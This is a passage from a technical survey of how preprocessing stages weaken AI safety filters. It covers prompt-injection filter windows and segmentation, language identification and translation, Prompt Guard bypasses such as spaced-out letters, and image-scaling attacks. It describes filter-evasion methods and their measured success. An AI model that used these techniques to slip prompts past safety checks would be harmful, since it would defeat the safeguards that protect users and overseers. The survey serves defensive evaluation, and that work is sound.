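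Repetition explains much of the gain. When the researchers repeated each question 30 times in its standard split, accuracy on random splits reached 73.7%, so varying the splits added only about one point. These figures mostly show that the model improved at the task in general, although the researchers call the method an effective way to reduce sensitivity to tokenization.

Neither study trained a safety filter. Training on random splits is still attractive for filters that face misspelled or disguised words, because tokenizers also break such words into unfamiliar fragments and the training takes little compute. A fair test would be to train one filter on standard splits and another on random ones, then compare how many altered attacks and harmless messages each one flags.

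### Inputs longer than the filter's window

A filter can assess only the tokens it receives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists the settings of 14 prompt injection filters. Ten have a window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024 and three have 2,048. For ten of the 14, the paper followed the developers' documentation and cut off whatever did not fit. The other four, Meta's three Prompt Guard models and a filter called Sheltron, scanned long inputs in several segments.

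A filter that cuts its input at 512 tokens examines about 5% of a 10,000-token research paper, perhaps the title, the abstract and a few lines of the introduction. A 2,048-token window covers about 20%. The target model may receive the whole paper, most of which a "safe" verdict would not cover.

A filter with a 512-token limit checks less of a document in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more tokens. The limit covers 512 words at one token per word, but only 128 at four.

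Truncating the input can also damage the filter's input format. Prismor, one of the 14 filters, places the text inside a chat template that ends with a marker for the filter's answer. The documented usage truncates the complete prompt at 512 tokens, which removes that marker from long inputs. The researchers truncated only the text to keep the template whole.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on research papers, résumés, emails and code reviews of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The injected text was written to look like it came from someone in authority, such as a conference organizer or a hiring manager. The table shows the range of results across the four document types, each with 100 synthetic examples.

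| Filter | Harmless documents flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's DeBERTa filter | 0% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| A DistilBERT filter | 100% | 0% |

None of these filters would be usable for such documents. Protect AI's filter passed everything and the DistilBERT filter blocked everything, so neither distinguished attacks from ordinary text. Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly every injection but also flagged a large share of the harmless documents. The pattern was the same on real documents.

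The injections could manipulate the models behind the filters. With no defence, Llama 3.1 8B always followed injections in research papers and résumés. GPT-5.6 gave the result the attacker wanted in 61% of cases on average, compared with 8% when the documents contained no injection.

Liu and colleagues did not establish why filters perform so poorly on long documents. They suggest that harmless text may dilute the signs of an injection, or that the injection's position may matter. Truncating the input would explain a filter that misses everything, but not one that flags everything.

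Splitting a document into segments, as Meta recommends, ensures that the filter receives every token. The usual rule is to block the document if any segment scores above the threshold. Splitting fixes the simplest failure, in which the filter misses an injection placed after the point where its input is cut off.

A segment boundary can still fall in the middle of an important passage. If one segment ends with "the meeting is not" and the next begins with "cancelled", neither contains the full statement. Overlapping segments solve this for short passages. Sheltron's segments are 1,024 tokens long and start 768 tokens apart, so neighbouring segments share 256 tokens, and any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one segment.

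Segmentation also raises the number of false alarms, because every extra segment is another chance to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document with n segments is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 10,000-token paper fills 20 segments of 512 tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per segment, the best figure Meta gave for its first Prompt Guard, the filter would block about 7.7% of harmless papers. At 3.9%, Prompt Guard's rate on unfamiliar English data, it would block more than half. Real errors are not independent, so these are rough estimates. Overlapping each segment by half would nearly double the number of segments and the computation required.

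A more basic limitation is that the filter scores each segment separately. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that instructions spread thinly across a long input can pass several common filters, even when the segments overlap, while the target model still recovers their full meaning. Liu and colleagues tried several segment sizes and concluded that segmentation alone was not enough.

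One remedy is to combine weak signals from neighbouring segments. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 harmless long inputs to estimate how high a segment's score normally gets, and set a background level of 0.1093. Their method adds up the amounts by which consecutive segments exceed that level. In their example, three segments scored about 0.32 each, below the blocking threshold of 0.5, but their combined excess was 0.628, enough to block the input. They demonstrated the method on a single attack and left open whether it would withstand an adaptive attack.

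Other proposed defenses include training filters on long attacks, which could increase false positives on ordinary long documents, and joining the most suspicious fragments to scan them together. The strictest option is to let the target model receive only text the filter has inspected. With a 512-token filter that judges one window at a time, this would rule out the long documents people use these models for, so a developer who wants that guarantee needs a filter with a much longer window.

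## Language identification and translation

A filter may misjudge a message written in a language that was rare in its training data. Many pipelines therefore detect the language first and use the result to decide how to process the text. The detection can be wrong, and even when it is right, the next component may handle the language poorly.

### How a language identifier works

Many identifiers use fastText, an open-source text classifier that is cheap enough to run on very large collections. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, describe how it works. FastText learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each common word and for short runs of letters. It adds up the vectors for a word and its letter runs, then averages the results for all the words into one vector, v. Each language l also has a learned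 vector, bₗ, and the probability that the text is in that language is

P(l) = exp(bₗ · v) / Σ exp(bₖ · v)

Here the number bₗ · v measures how well the text matches language l, and the sum covers every language k that the identifier can recognize. The identifier labels the text with the most probable language.

Letter sequences help the identifier classify words that were not in its training data, but each sequence is weak evidence. For example, "Sunday" contains "und", the German word for "and". In a full English sentence, the other words outweigh such coincidences, but a one-word message provides little other evidence.

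The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the identifier still matches text in a language it does not cover to one that it does. The standard fastText identifier covers 176 languages, and GlotLID, which uses the same method, covers more than 2,000. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), large projects use GlotLID and a similar system, OpenLID, to sort web pages into training data for language models. A web page usually gives an identifier much more text than a chat message does.

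### What pipelines do with the label

The language label can determine which classifier checks the text. The moderation company Sightengine has separate profanity rules for different languages. Its *FAQ / Text Moderation* recommends that customers specify the language, but the service can also detect it and apply the matching rules. The service uses English if a text contains only punctuation or emoji, and a default language if the text's language is very different from those on the customer's list. The label can also determine which target model answers. *Module 5*, a tutorial from the network company F5, sends prompts identified as French to a model made by the French company Mistral.

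Other pipelines use the label to decide whether to translate. Mastra's *LanguageDetector*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, uses a language model to identify a message's language and can translate the message before the target model receives it. Developers can instead block the message, log a warning or just record the language. They also choose whether the software stops the message or assumes it is in an expected language when detection fails. A tool from Guardrails AI similarly translates the target model's replies into the language the developer expects.

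The third use is to reject languages that a filter does not support. F5's *Prompt Injection* describes a filter that works only in English and warns that attacks in any other language "will not be detected". F5 tells developers to run its language identifier first and let only English through. The identifier rejects nothing by default, so attacks in French, for example, get past both tools unless the developer follows this instruction. F5's *Prompt Guard*, an experimental filter, covers eight languages and carries the same warning. Rejecting unsupported languages blocks these attacks but also turns away honest users who write in those languages.

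Products also differ in how they treat text whose language they cannot identify. F5's *Language Identification* labels text "unknown" if the confidence is too low, and the instructions for the English-only filter imply that such text is rejected. Protect AI's *Language Scanner* instead marks text as valid, with a risk score of zero, if no language reaches the confidence threshold. This is reasonable if the next filter is multilingual, but not if it handles only English.

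A service may be able to identify a language but not classify text written in it. Microsoft's *Language support for Content Moderator API*, which documents an older service, lists dozens of languages for detection, including Arabic in Latin letters, but only English for machine-assisted classification.

### Three different failures

Failures outside English have different causes, though people often call them all "language" problems. In misidentification, the text gets the wrong language label, so it may go to the wrong filter or skip translation. With weak coverage, the filter performs poorly in the user's language even when the text is labeled correctly. In mistranslation, the translated text no longer means what the user wrote, although the label and the English filter may both be fine.

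A more accurate language identifier prevents only the failures caused by misidentification. It makes no difference in a pipeline that sends every message to the same multilingual filter, because that pipeline doesn't use the language label.

### Errors on short and informal text

F5 reports that its identifier is about 76% accurate on texts of one to five tokens, 96% on six to ten, and 99% on eleven or more. Even 99% is low for a component that rejects messages. If every mistake led to a rejection, a service would reject 10,000 of every million longer messages, compared with 500 for the production classifier that Anthropic described. F5 does not break the figures down by language, so the error rate for English alone could be much lower.

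Radoła and colleagues found a similar pattern in GlotLID. It gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 on a set of clean sentences but 0.31 on single words. It labelled the informal English phrase "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

GlotLID's training data consists mostly of longer text, so the researchers trained a new identifier on single words as well as sentences. The average probability for single words rose to 0.50, while that for sentences fell slightly, to 0.96. The improvement came from training on single words rather than from the new identifier's smaller set of 125 languages, since a version covering the same languages but trained with GlotLID's original method performed almost exactly like GlotLID.

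Informal writing also causes errors. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight language identifiers on several kinds of text. The table gives GlotLID's F1 scores out of 100, which combine missed and mistaken labels. It includes only languages that GlotLID supports.

| Kind of text | Languages | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionally translated sentences | 198 | 95.7 |
| Children's stories | 68 | 95.4 |
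| Sentences written for reading aloud | 88 | 90.9 |
| Translations into less common languages | 72 | 87.1 |
| Tweets | 6 | 71.8 |

The collections contain different languages, so informality may not explain the whole drop. LangID, a much older and simpler identifier, scored 77.4 on tweets, higher than GlotLID. A good score on formal text is therefore a poor guide to which identifier suits a chatbot.

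Results on web text are similar. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label more than 370,000 lines in 109 languages and language varieties. Counting only the languages each identifier covers, GlotLID's F1 score was 68.6, compared with 96.5 on professionally translated text. The best of the eight identifiers, Google's CLD2, scored 79.3. These averages weight rare languages as heavily as English, so they are worse than what most users of a large service would experience. On the other hand, the researchers used existing identifiers to find the text, which left out anything those identifiers could not recognize at all.

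Mastra uses a language model as the identifier, which is not clearly an improvement. In the same study, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5 on 76 widely supported languages. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. GlotLID also needs far less computation. Newer language models may have narrowed the gap in scores.

### Mixed, romanized and dialectal text

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence. An identifier that returns one label cannot describe such a sentence correctly, so Ojo and colleagues took each identifier's two most probable languages. Most identifiers almost never got both right. The best result for any language pair was 16%, for OpenLID on sentences mixing Basque and Spanish. About half the time, the identifiers found only one of the two languages.

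This matters for filters that accept only certain languages. F5's identifier requires every language it detects to be on the developer's list. The rule is sensible, but it has no effect on a language the identifier misses.

The MaskLID method tries to detect a second language in a sentence by identifying the main one, removing the words that fit it and running the identifier again on the rest. With GlotLID, it found exactly the right pair of languages in 31% of mixed sentences in the development tests by Radoła and colleagues. It also detected second languages that were not there, so the share of single-language sentences labelled correctly fell from 98% to 69%. With the identifier trained on single words, the method labelled 39% of mixed sentences and 96% of single-language sentences correctly.

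Romanized text, which uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, lacks one of the best clues to its language. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example of a Hindi speaker who types "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"), and estimates that hundreds of millions of people use digital services this way. Hindi and Urdu, which are easy to tell apart in their usual scripts, are easily confused in Latin letters. Most Indian languages also have no standard Latin spelling.

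*Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) introduced the first identifier for romanized Indian languages, along with a test collection. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) raised the best F1 score on 20 of these languages from 74.7% to 88.2%. Most of the gain came from artificial training text that imitated how people vary their spelling. A simple classifier trained only on that text reached 85.4%. Better training data can therefore reduce errors on romanized text, but an F1 score of 88.2% still leaves many errors for a component that decides which filter runs.

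Even people disagree about how to label dialects. In the web text study, human annotators gave 2,043 lines two different labels, and for about 60% of these lines both labels were varieties of Arabic. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues find this unsurprising because the varieties have no sharp boundaries between them.

Social media moderation has also had trouble with Arabic dialects. In 2022 the consultancy BSR completed a human rights review of how Meta had moderated content from Israel and Palestine. BSR found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were "likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than other dialects" (quoted in The Intercept, 2022). It attributed this to the dialect being less common and to training data that probably reproduced human reviewers' mistakes. According to TIMEP, a Middle East policy institute, BSR also found a lack of reviewers who understood Palestinian dialects. These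 findings concern weak coverage and would apply even if Meta's software had labelled every post's dialect correctly, though critics sometimes cite such cases as examples of misrouted dialects.

### Misleading an identifier on purpose

The closest published attack targets speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper model detects the language of a recording before transcribing it, unless the user specifies the language. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) added almost inaudible noise to recordings so that Whisper would detect the wrong language. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate can exceed 100% when the software adds many words.

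For Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in Whisper's training data, the error rate rose above 100%. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, it could reach 75% or more. Transcripts in the rarest languages were mostly a meaningless mixture of the true language and the one Whisper wrongly detected. Applying a single noise pattern to every recording also worked, though less well.

The experiment measured damage to transcripts and did not include a safety filter. An attacker could benefit if a filter checked the garbled transcript while the target model, or a human audience, heard the recording. Olivier and Raj suggest that attacks on transcription could let hateful recordings past a platform's filter, but did not test this.

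The attack also required full access to Whisper's parameters, which are public, and the researchers altered digital files rather than sound in a room. If the speaker's language is already known, an application can avoid the problem by specifying the language, so that Whisper skips language detection. Adding random noise before transcription is a more general defence. Olivier and Raj tested it against a different attack, which targeted the transcription directly. The noise reduced the error rate from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

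No published attack seems to target the language identifier of an LLM safety pipeline. The error rates for text in the previous sections come from ordinary writing, and nobody appears to have measured how often such errors let a harmful request reach a model that then answers it. Misidentification is a plausible weakness, but its practical importance is unknown.

### Filters that perform poorly in a language

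The evidence for weak coverage is better. Protect AI's documentation cites an early paper on the subject, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Studies from that year are now mainly of historical interest because companies have since replaced the chat models they tested. More recent studies test the filters themselves.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested filters on prompts from Taiwan, using data from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum. Of the 665 test prompts, 133 (20%) were unsafe, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of those (43.6%). The researchers then trained it further on other prompts from their collection.

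| Filter | Local training examples | Unsafe prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 43.6% | 2.6% |
| TWGuard | 16,267 | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TWGuard, smaller balanced set | 2,336 | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| TWGuard, smallest set | 1,078 | 2.3% | 1.7% |

About a thousand training examples were enough to remove most of the misses. The larger set mainly reduced false positives, probably because only 7% of its prompts were unsafe, compared with about half in the smaller sets. The three trained versions missed eight, five and three unsafe prompts, which are too few to compare their miss rates reliably.

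Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Mandarin, which could explain many of its misses. But TWGuard also had a higher F1 score than two filters trained on much more Mandarin text. One of them, Qwen3Guard, was trained on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts. In its strict mode, it caught many unsafe prompts but also flagged 21 harmless ones (3.9%), 18 of which involved politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which the Taiwanese annotators considered ordinary political discussion.

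Correct language identification could not have prevented such errors, because "Mandarin" was the right label. The word 媳婦 usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere. Taiwanese internet users also mix in words from Hokkien, another Chinese language, and spell them with characters chosen for their sound. About 69% of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed were apparently casual questions that make an offensive point, a format typical of Taiwanese forums.

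The test probably overstates TWGuard's performance. Its training and test prompts came from the same two sources, and the same team set the labelling rules for both. PTT supplied 621 of the 669 unsafe prompts that came directly from users, so the filter may have learned that forum's style. Chu and colleagues did test both filters on a separate collection, ToxicChat, where TWGuard's F1 score was 0.645 and the original filter's was 0.538. This suggests that the local training did not harm the filter's general ability. Chu and colleagues did not test whether target models would have answered the prompts that the filters missed, or how TWGuard performs against an adaptive attack.

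### Translating everything into English

Training a filter for every language and region takes a lot of work. The alternative is to translate each message and rely on a good English filter. Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, built such a system. It translates every non-English prompt into English, then converts the translation into tokens and keeps only the first 64. It combines three scores:

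- how closely the text resembles known harmful and harmless prompts,
- the verdict of a classifier trained on jailbreaks,
- the verdict of a general language classifier that has had no such training.

If the scores disagree or the total is near the threshold, a person decides.

The paper reports that Sentra-Guard missed only one of 24,145 attacks, or 0.004%, and took 47 milliseconds per prompt. Two inconsistencies cast doubt on the miss rate. Hasan and colleagues say they reserved 15% of a collection called HarmBench-28K for testing. That would be only about 4,200 prompts, not 24,145, if the collection has about 28,000, as its name suggests. They also say they kept a second collection entirely separate from training, but elsewhere list it as part of the training data. If many of the test prompts were also used in training, a nearly perfect score would be unsurprising.

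The multilingual results are much weaker than the headline result. The table shows the share of attacks that Sentra-Guard missed when placed in front of each of four target models. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Language | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | – | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| French | 1.3% | – | 1.9% | – |
| Spanish | – | 1.8% | – | 3.8% |
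| Arabic | 2.5% | – | – | 5.7% |
| Hindi | – | 3.2% | – | – |

Even in English, these miss rates are more than a hundred times the headline figure. Hasan and colleagues write that detection exceeded 96% in every case, but the rate for Arabic with Mistral was 94.3%. The results also vary by target model, even though the filter checks the prompt before the model receives it and should give the same English prompts the same verdict for every model. The researchers may have used different prompts for each model or included the models' replies in some checks, but they do not explain the difference.

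In every comparison the table allows, Sentra-Guard missed more attacks in other languages than in English. Mistranslation could be the reason. The researchers call the translation step critical to their results, but they don't report testing the system without it or measuring how accurately it preserved meaning. Attacks on the undefended models also succeeded less often in Arabic than in English (86.7% versus 93.5% for GPT-4o), so some of the extra misses may have been harmless.

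Hasan and colleagues say their system protects more than 100 languages, but they evaluate it on five widely spoken ones. They acknowledge that translation may fail to preserve harmful intent in less common languages and heavily mixed text, the cases where a developer would most want an alternative to training a new filter. They nevertheless assume in their threat model that the translator is trusted, which rules out mistranslation as a means of attack.

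The 64-token limit, an eighth of Prompt Guard's window, is a separate weakness. It allows perhaps 50 English words and would cover less than 1% of a 10,000-token document. The paper doesn't report the length of its test prompts or how many exceeded the limit. A high detection rate on short prompts would not carry over to longer ones.

The consequences of a mistranslation depend on which version of the message the target model receives. If the filter checks an English translation but the model answers the original, any loss of meaning creates a parser differential, and a modern multilingual model may understand the original better than the translator did. The description of Sentra-Guard does not specify which version the model receives. Mastra's tool can pass the translation on to the target model, so a filter placed after the tool would check the same text that the model receives. A mistranslation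 could then no longer hide a request from the filter without also hiding it from the model, but the model might answer a question that an honest user did not ask.

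## How one stage changes the next

Each preprocessing stage works on the output of the stage before it. Changing the order of the stages can therefore change the result, and fixing one stage can create a weakness in the next.

### One sentence in two orders

Chester used the harmless sentence "hi there this is a test" to examine Prompt Guard 2, the current version of Meta's filter. A pipeline might have one stage that deletes spaces and another that splits text into words.

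| Order | After one stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Split, then delete spaces | Six words, with the spaces still attached | "hi", "there", "this", "is", "a", "test" |
| Delete spaces, then split | "hitherethisisatest" | Either the same six words or "hit", "here", "this", "is", "a", "test" |

If the tokenizer splits the text before the spaces are deleted, it can use them to find the word boundaries. Otherwise, it has to infer the boundaries from the letters, which can be divided into words in two ways.

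Prompt Guard 2 deletes spaces before its normalization step, which applies NFKC, deletes spaces again and reapplies NFKC. The second deletion removes ordinary spaces that NFKC can create, for example from the wide space used in East Asian typesetting. Deleting a space can leave text that is no longer normalized, which the second round of NFKC corrects. For example, if the input is "cafe´" with a free-standing accent, the first round turns the accent into a space followed by a combining accent. Deleting that space puts the combining accent directly after the "e", and the second round joins the two into "é".

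Cutting a text before tokenizing it can also change the tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that most widely used tokenizers don't guarantee that tokenizing two pieces separately and joining the results gives the same tokens as tokenizing the whole text. With the merges described earlier, byte-pair encoding turns "carpets" into "car", "pet" and "s". If a segment boundary falls after "carp", the two halves become "car", "p" and "et", "s", and the token "pet" is lost. A filter that scans long documents in segments can avoid this by tokenizing the whole document before cutting it.

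Normalization can also remove evidence that another check uses. The detector in *Broken-Token* looks for text with unusually few characters per token. "S u n d a y" produces about six tokens, but after a stage deletes the spaces, "Sunday" may produce only one and look ordinary. Such a detector should therefore run before that stage, even if the classifier works better after it.

The order of some stages hardly matters. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) describes cropping and resizing as almost commutative, meaning that either order gives nearly the same image if the sizes are adjusted. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels a side to 256 and then keeping the central 224 gives roughly the same result as keeping the central 896 and then shrinking those to 224.

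### How Meta repaired Prompt Guard

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024. Within days, the security company Robust Intelligence reported in *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) that spacing out the letters of a prompt defeated the filter. The filter had flagged all 450 harmful prompts in the company's test, but after the change it labelled 449 of them benign.

These figures measure only whether prompts passed the filter. The company gave examples of language models understanding spaced-out text, but no success rate. It also reported no results for harmless prompts, so the perfect score before the change may partly reflect a filter that flagged too much.

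The company attributed the failure to training. Meta built Prompt Guard by further training Microsoft's mDeBERTa model, and the researchers compared each token's vector in the two models. The vectors for words such as "poem" and "news" had changed most, while those for single letters had hardly changed. This suggests that Meta's training data contained few prompts broken into letters. The comparison doesn't prove the cause, because the average change across all shared tokens was tiny (less than 0.0003). The researchers also did not retrain the filter on spaced-out text to see whether the failure disappeared.

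Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*, a version of the post published after Cisco acquired the company, reports that Meta fixed the problem. One early repair changed the classifier's input rather than the classifier itself. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for a software wrapper around the filter, describes a "hotfix" that removes spaces that break up larger tokens. The wrapper applies the hotfix by default, but a developer who loads the model without such a wrapper doesn't get it. The documentation reports no test of how well the hotfix works.

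Meta announced Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy*. According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the new tokenizer resists attacks that insert spaces or fragment tokens. Meta also expanded the training data, adding examples from attacks on earlier versions, and changed the training objective to penalize overconfident errors on harmless prompts. The table gives Meta's results on a private set of English jailbreaks and on AgentDojo, a test of AI agents.

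| Filter | Jailbreaks caught while flagging 1% of harmless prompts | Agent attacks prevented at a 3% loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 88.7% | 78.4% |

Meta attributes the large gain on jailbreaks to the new training objective and gives no separate figure for the tokenizer. To measure the tokenizer's contribution, Meta would have to compare two filters trained the same way but with different tokenizers, on both ordinary and spaced-out attacks.

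Deleting spaces turns "S u n d a y" and "Sunday" into the same string, so the classifier cannot treat them differently, but it also removes the real word boundaries. Five weeks after Meta's announcement, Chester reported that certain wordings could exploit the resulting ambiguity about where words begin and end, so that Prompt Guard 2 received misleading words while the target model received the intended ones. A test of a tokenizer is therefore informative only if it includes the normalization that comes before it. A narrower repair would close up only words that someone has spaced out, as the Polish filter described earlier does, but it would have to rely on a guess about which spaces split a word.

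Chester presents little evidence about target models. The post shows a few responses from OpenAI's o3 and a Qwen model, and the Qwen example involved a harmless instruction about writing style. Chester could observe how the filter processed each prompt but not how the target models did, and says the research was not a study of those models' defences.

A prompt that passes Prompt Guard 2 may still face other checks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used in production at Meta that combines Prompt Guard 2 with two other checks. One audits an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has redirected it, and the other looks for insecure code the agent has written.

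### When preprocessing gets in the attacker's way

An attacker who does not know a pipeline's preprocessing may waste effort on changes that never reach the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues measured this with attacks that repeatedly alter an image and observe only the resulting label. An attack succeeds when the label changes, and it is stronger if it needs a smaller alteration. Their main target was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network.

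The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images for one of the strongest attacks. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A larger distance means a harder task for the attacker. The resized images started at 1,024 pixels a side and ended at 224.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
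|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Cropping gives the simplest explanation, because an attacker who doesn't know about it also alters the border, which the pipeline removes. The full image is about 14% wider than the cropped one (256 / 224 ≈ 1.14), and across the attacks tested, ignoring the crop increased the distance by about 8% to 16%. In the tests that varied the number of queries, progress levelled off after about 10,000, and attacks that ignored the preprocessing never did as well as those that accounted for it.

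Once the attacker knew the preprocessing, cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing no longer gave the defender an advantage. With JPEG compression, the informed attacker needed a smaller alteration than with no preprocessing. Only the neural compressor kept a large advantage, with a distance more than four times the baseline. Such a stage also changes harmless images, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that preprocessing used as a defence can change the classifier's answers on ordinary inputs.

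Keeping the preprocessing secret offers little protection. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository, Sitawarin and colleagues identified common resizing settings with about 49 queries on average. They needed about 632 when they didn't assume a common setting. Both are small compared with the 10,000 queries an attack may use, and an attacker who has identified a stage once can reuse the information on many images.

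### Weak scaling combined with a weak classifier

Resizing can also help an attacker. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) studies attacks that hide a small change to an image rather than a whole picture. The change exploits a weakness in the classifier, and the scaling flaw makes the change harder to see at full size.

The experiment used OpenCV's linear scaling to shrink 672×672-pixel images to the 224×224 pixels that the ResNet-50 network accepts. An attempt counted as a success if the network mislabeled the image and the alteration stayed below a fixed limit. With 20,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded 53% of the time against the network alone. Adding the scaling stage gave these results.

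| Attacker | No repair before scaling | Median filter before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scaling stage and any repair | 60% | 34% |
| Accounts for both | 90% | 67% |

The median filter, one of the repairs that worked against the original scaling attack, also hindered the uninformed attacker here. But an informed attacker still did better against the repaired pipeline than against the network with no scaling stage.

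The filter succeeded earlier because the attack required large changes. To replace one picture with another, an attacker has to move many median values a long way, which leaves obvious traces. An alteration that fools a classifier can be much smaller, so the attacker needs to move each median only slightly. The three detectors from *Decamouflage* also failed because the alterations were too small to produce the large differences or frequency peaks that those detectors measure.

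One of the five defences withstood the attack. It replaces each vulnerable pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. Averaged over many choices, this gives every pixel in the neighbourhood equal weight, much as area scaling does, so the attacker has no especially influential pixels to target. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should repair the underlying weakness instead of blocking one attack that exploits it.

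The combined attack also worked on a commercial image service from Tencent. On 100 images, with 3,000 queries each, it succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the version that ignored scaling. The queries cost $1.18 per image. Success in both experiments meant causing a wrong label, and neither experiment tested whether a harmful image could pass a safety filter and still get a harmful answer from a target model.

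Sitawarin and colleagues found that resizing greatly hindered an uninformed attacker. Much of the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues' results comes from how the two studies measure an alteration. Gao and colleagues divide the distance by the scaling ratio, because the same total change is less noticeable when spread over more pixels. Dividing Sitawarin and colleagues' figures for nearest-neighbour resizing by its ratio of about 4.6 reduces the uninformed attacker's distance from 16.5 to 3.6, the same as with no preprocessing, and the informed attacker's from 3.7 to 0.8. By this measure, nearest-neighbour resizing gave the defender no advantage even against an uninformed attacker, and it made an informed attacker much stronger.

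How distance is measured matters just as much for chains of stages. Sitawarin and colleagues tested three combinations of resizing with other steps, using a different attack that aimed for a particular wrong label. The informed attacker's distances were 97.9, 153.7 and 49.0, compared with 19.1 for the network alone, but dividing by the scaling ratios reduces them to roughly 24, 38 and 21. The defender's remaining advantage is much smaller after this adjustment, and it is clearest for the chain that included JPEG compression.

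Neither measure fits every safety filter. The average change per pixel is a better guide to what a person might notice, although a few pixels can change much more than the average. An attacker who doesn't need to deceive a human viewer may care only whether the target model can still interpret the image.

### What to retest after a change

Developers can check a preprocessing change with little compute by running the old and new versions on the same stored inputs and comparing the outputs. An unchanged, deterministic classifier will return the same verdict wherever the two outputs match, so only inputs whose outputs differ need new verdicts. The comparison can also catch unintended changes, such as a software update that alters how it shrinks images.

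Functional tests can show whether a change has damaged ordinary use. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), which proposes a tokenizer defence against forged control markers, tests whether a model can copy a block of text exactly, find its first marker, count the markers and redact them. These tasks are useful because each has one correct answer. However, the scoring for copying and redaction ignores differences in spacing, so those tests could miss a fault like the one in Prompt Guard 2.

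Rerunning stored attacks is a weaker test of security, because a repair designed for a known attack will usually stop it. Prompt Guard 2 could do well on spaced-out letters and still have the new ambiguity. Testers also need to adjust attack settings when the pipeline changes. Sitawarin and colleagues found that choosing the right settings usually made an attack about 1.5 times as effective, and in one case 15 times. If testers keep the old settings, a new stage may look safer than it is.

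A developer who tests the scaler and the classifier separately could underestimate the risk of using them together. Gao and colleagues found that their combined attack worked much better than one that first fooled the classifier and then tried to hide the result from the scaling stage.

Replacing a filter with a newer version needs the same care. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2 as a drop-in replacement for the first version in all use cases. It accepts the same kind of input but looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions. In the long-document tests by Liu and colleagues, it also flagged far more harmless documents than the first version. A developer who switched without testing it on long documents could block many honest users.

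The tests a developer needs depend on which part of the pipeline has changed.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Image scaling method, software library or upload limit | The filter and any attack detectors on the newly scaled images, including the largest permitted uploads |
| Text normalization | Token boundaries, false positives in each supported language, and detectors that rely on unusual characters or tokens |
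| Tokenizer | The classifier, which usually needs retraining, and how much text fits in its window |
| Classifier or threshold | Ordinary attacks, altered attacks and harmless inputs of realistic length |
| Target model | Altered prompts that pass the filter, to see whether the new model understands and answers them |

Upload limits are easy to overlook because changing one requires no new code. In a test on photographs of faces, Gao and colleagues raised the image size from 672 to 1,120 pixels a side and kept the classifier and scaling method the same. With 10,000 queries, the attack's success rate rose from 59.6% to 90.4%.

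A new target model can likewise increase the risk without any change to the filter. Chester expects developers to use Prompt Guard 2 mainly with small models that they run themselves, and such models may fail to understand some of the altered prompts that get past the filter. If a developer switches to a more capable model, the same prompts will still get past the filter, but more of them may produce a harmful answer.

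## Which part of the pipeline fails first

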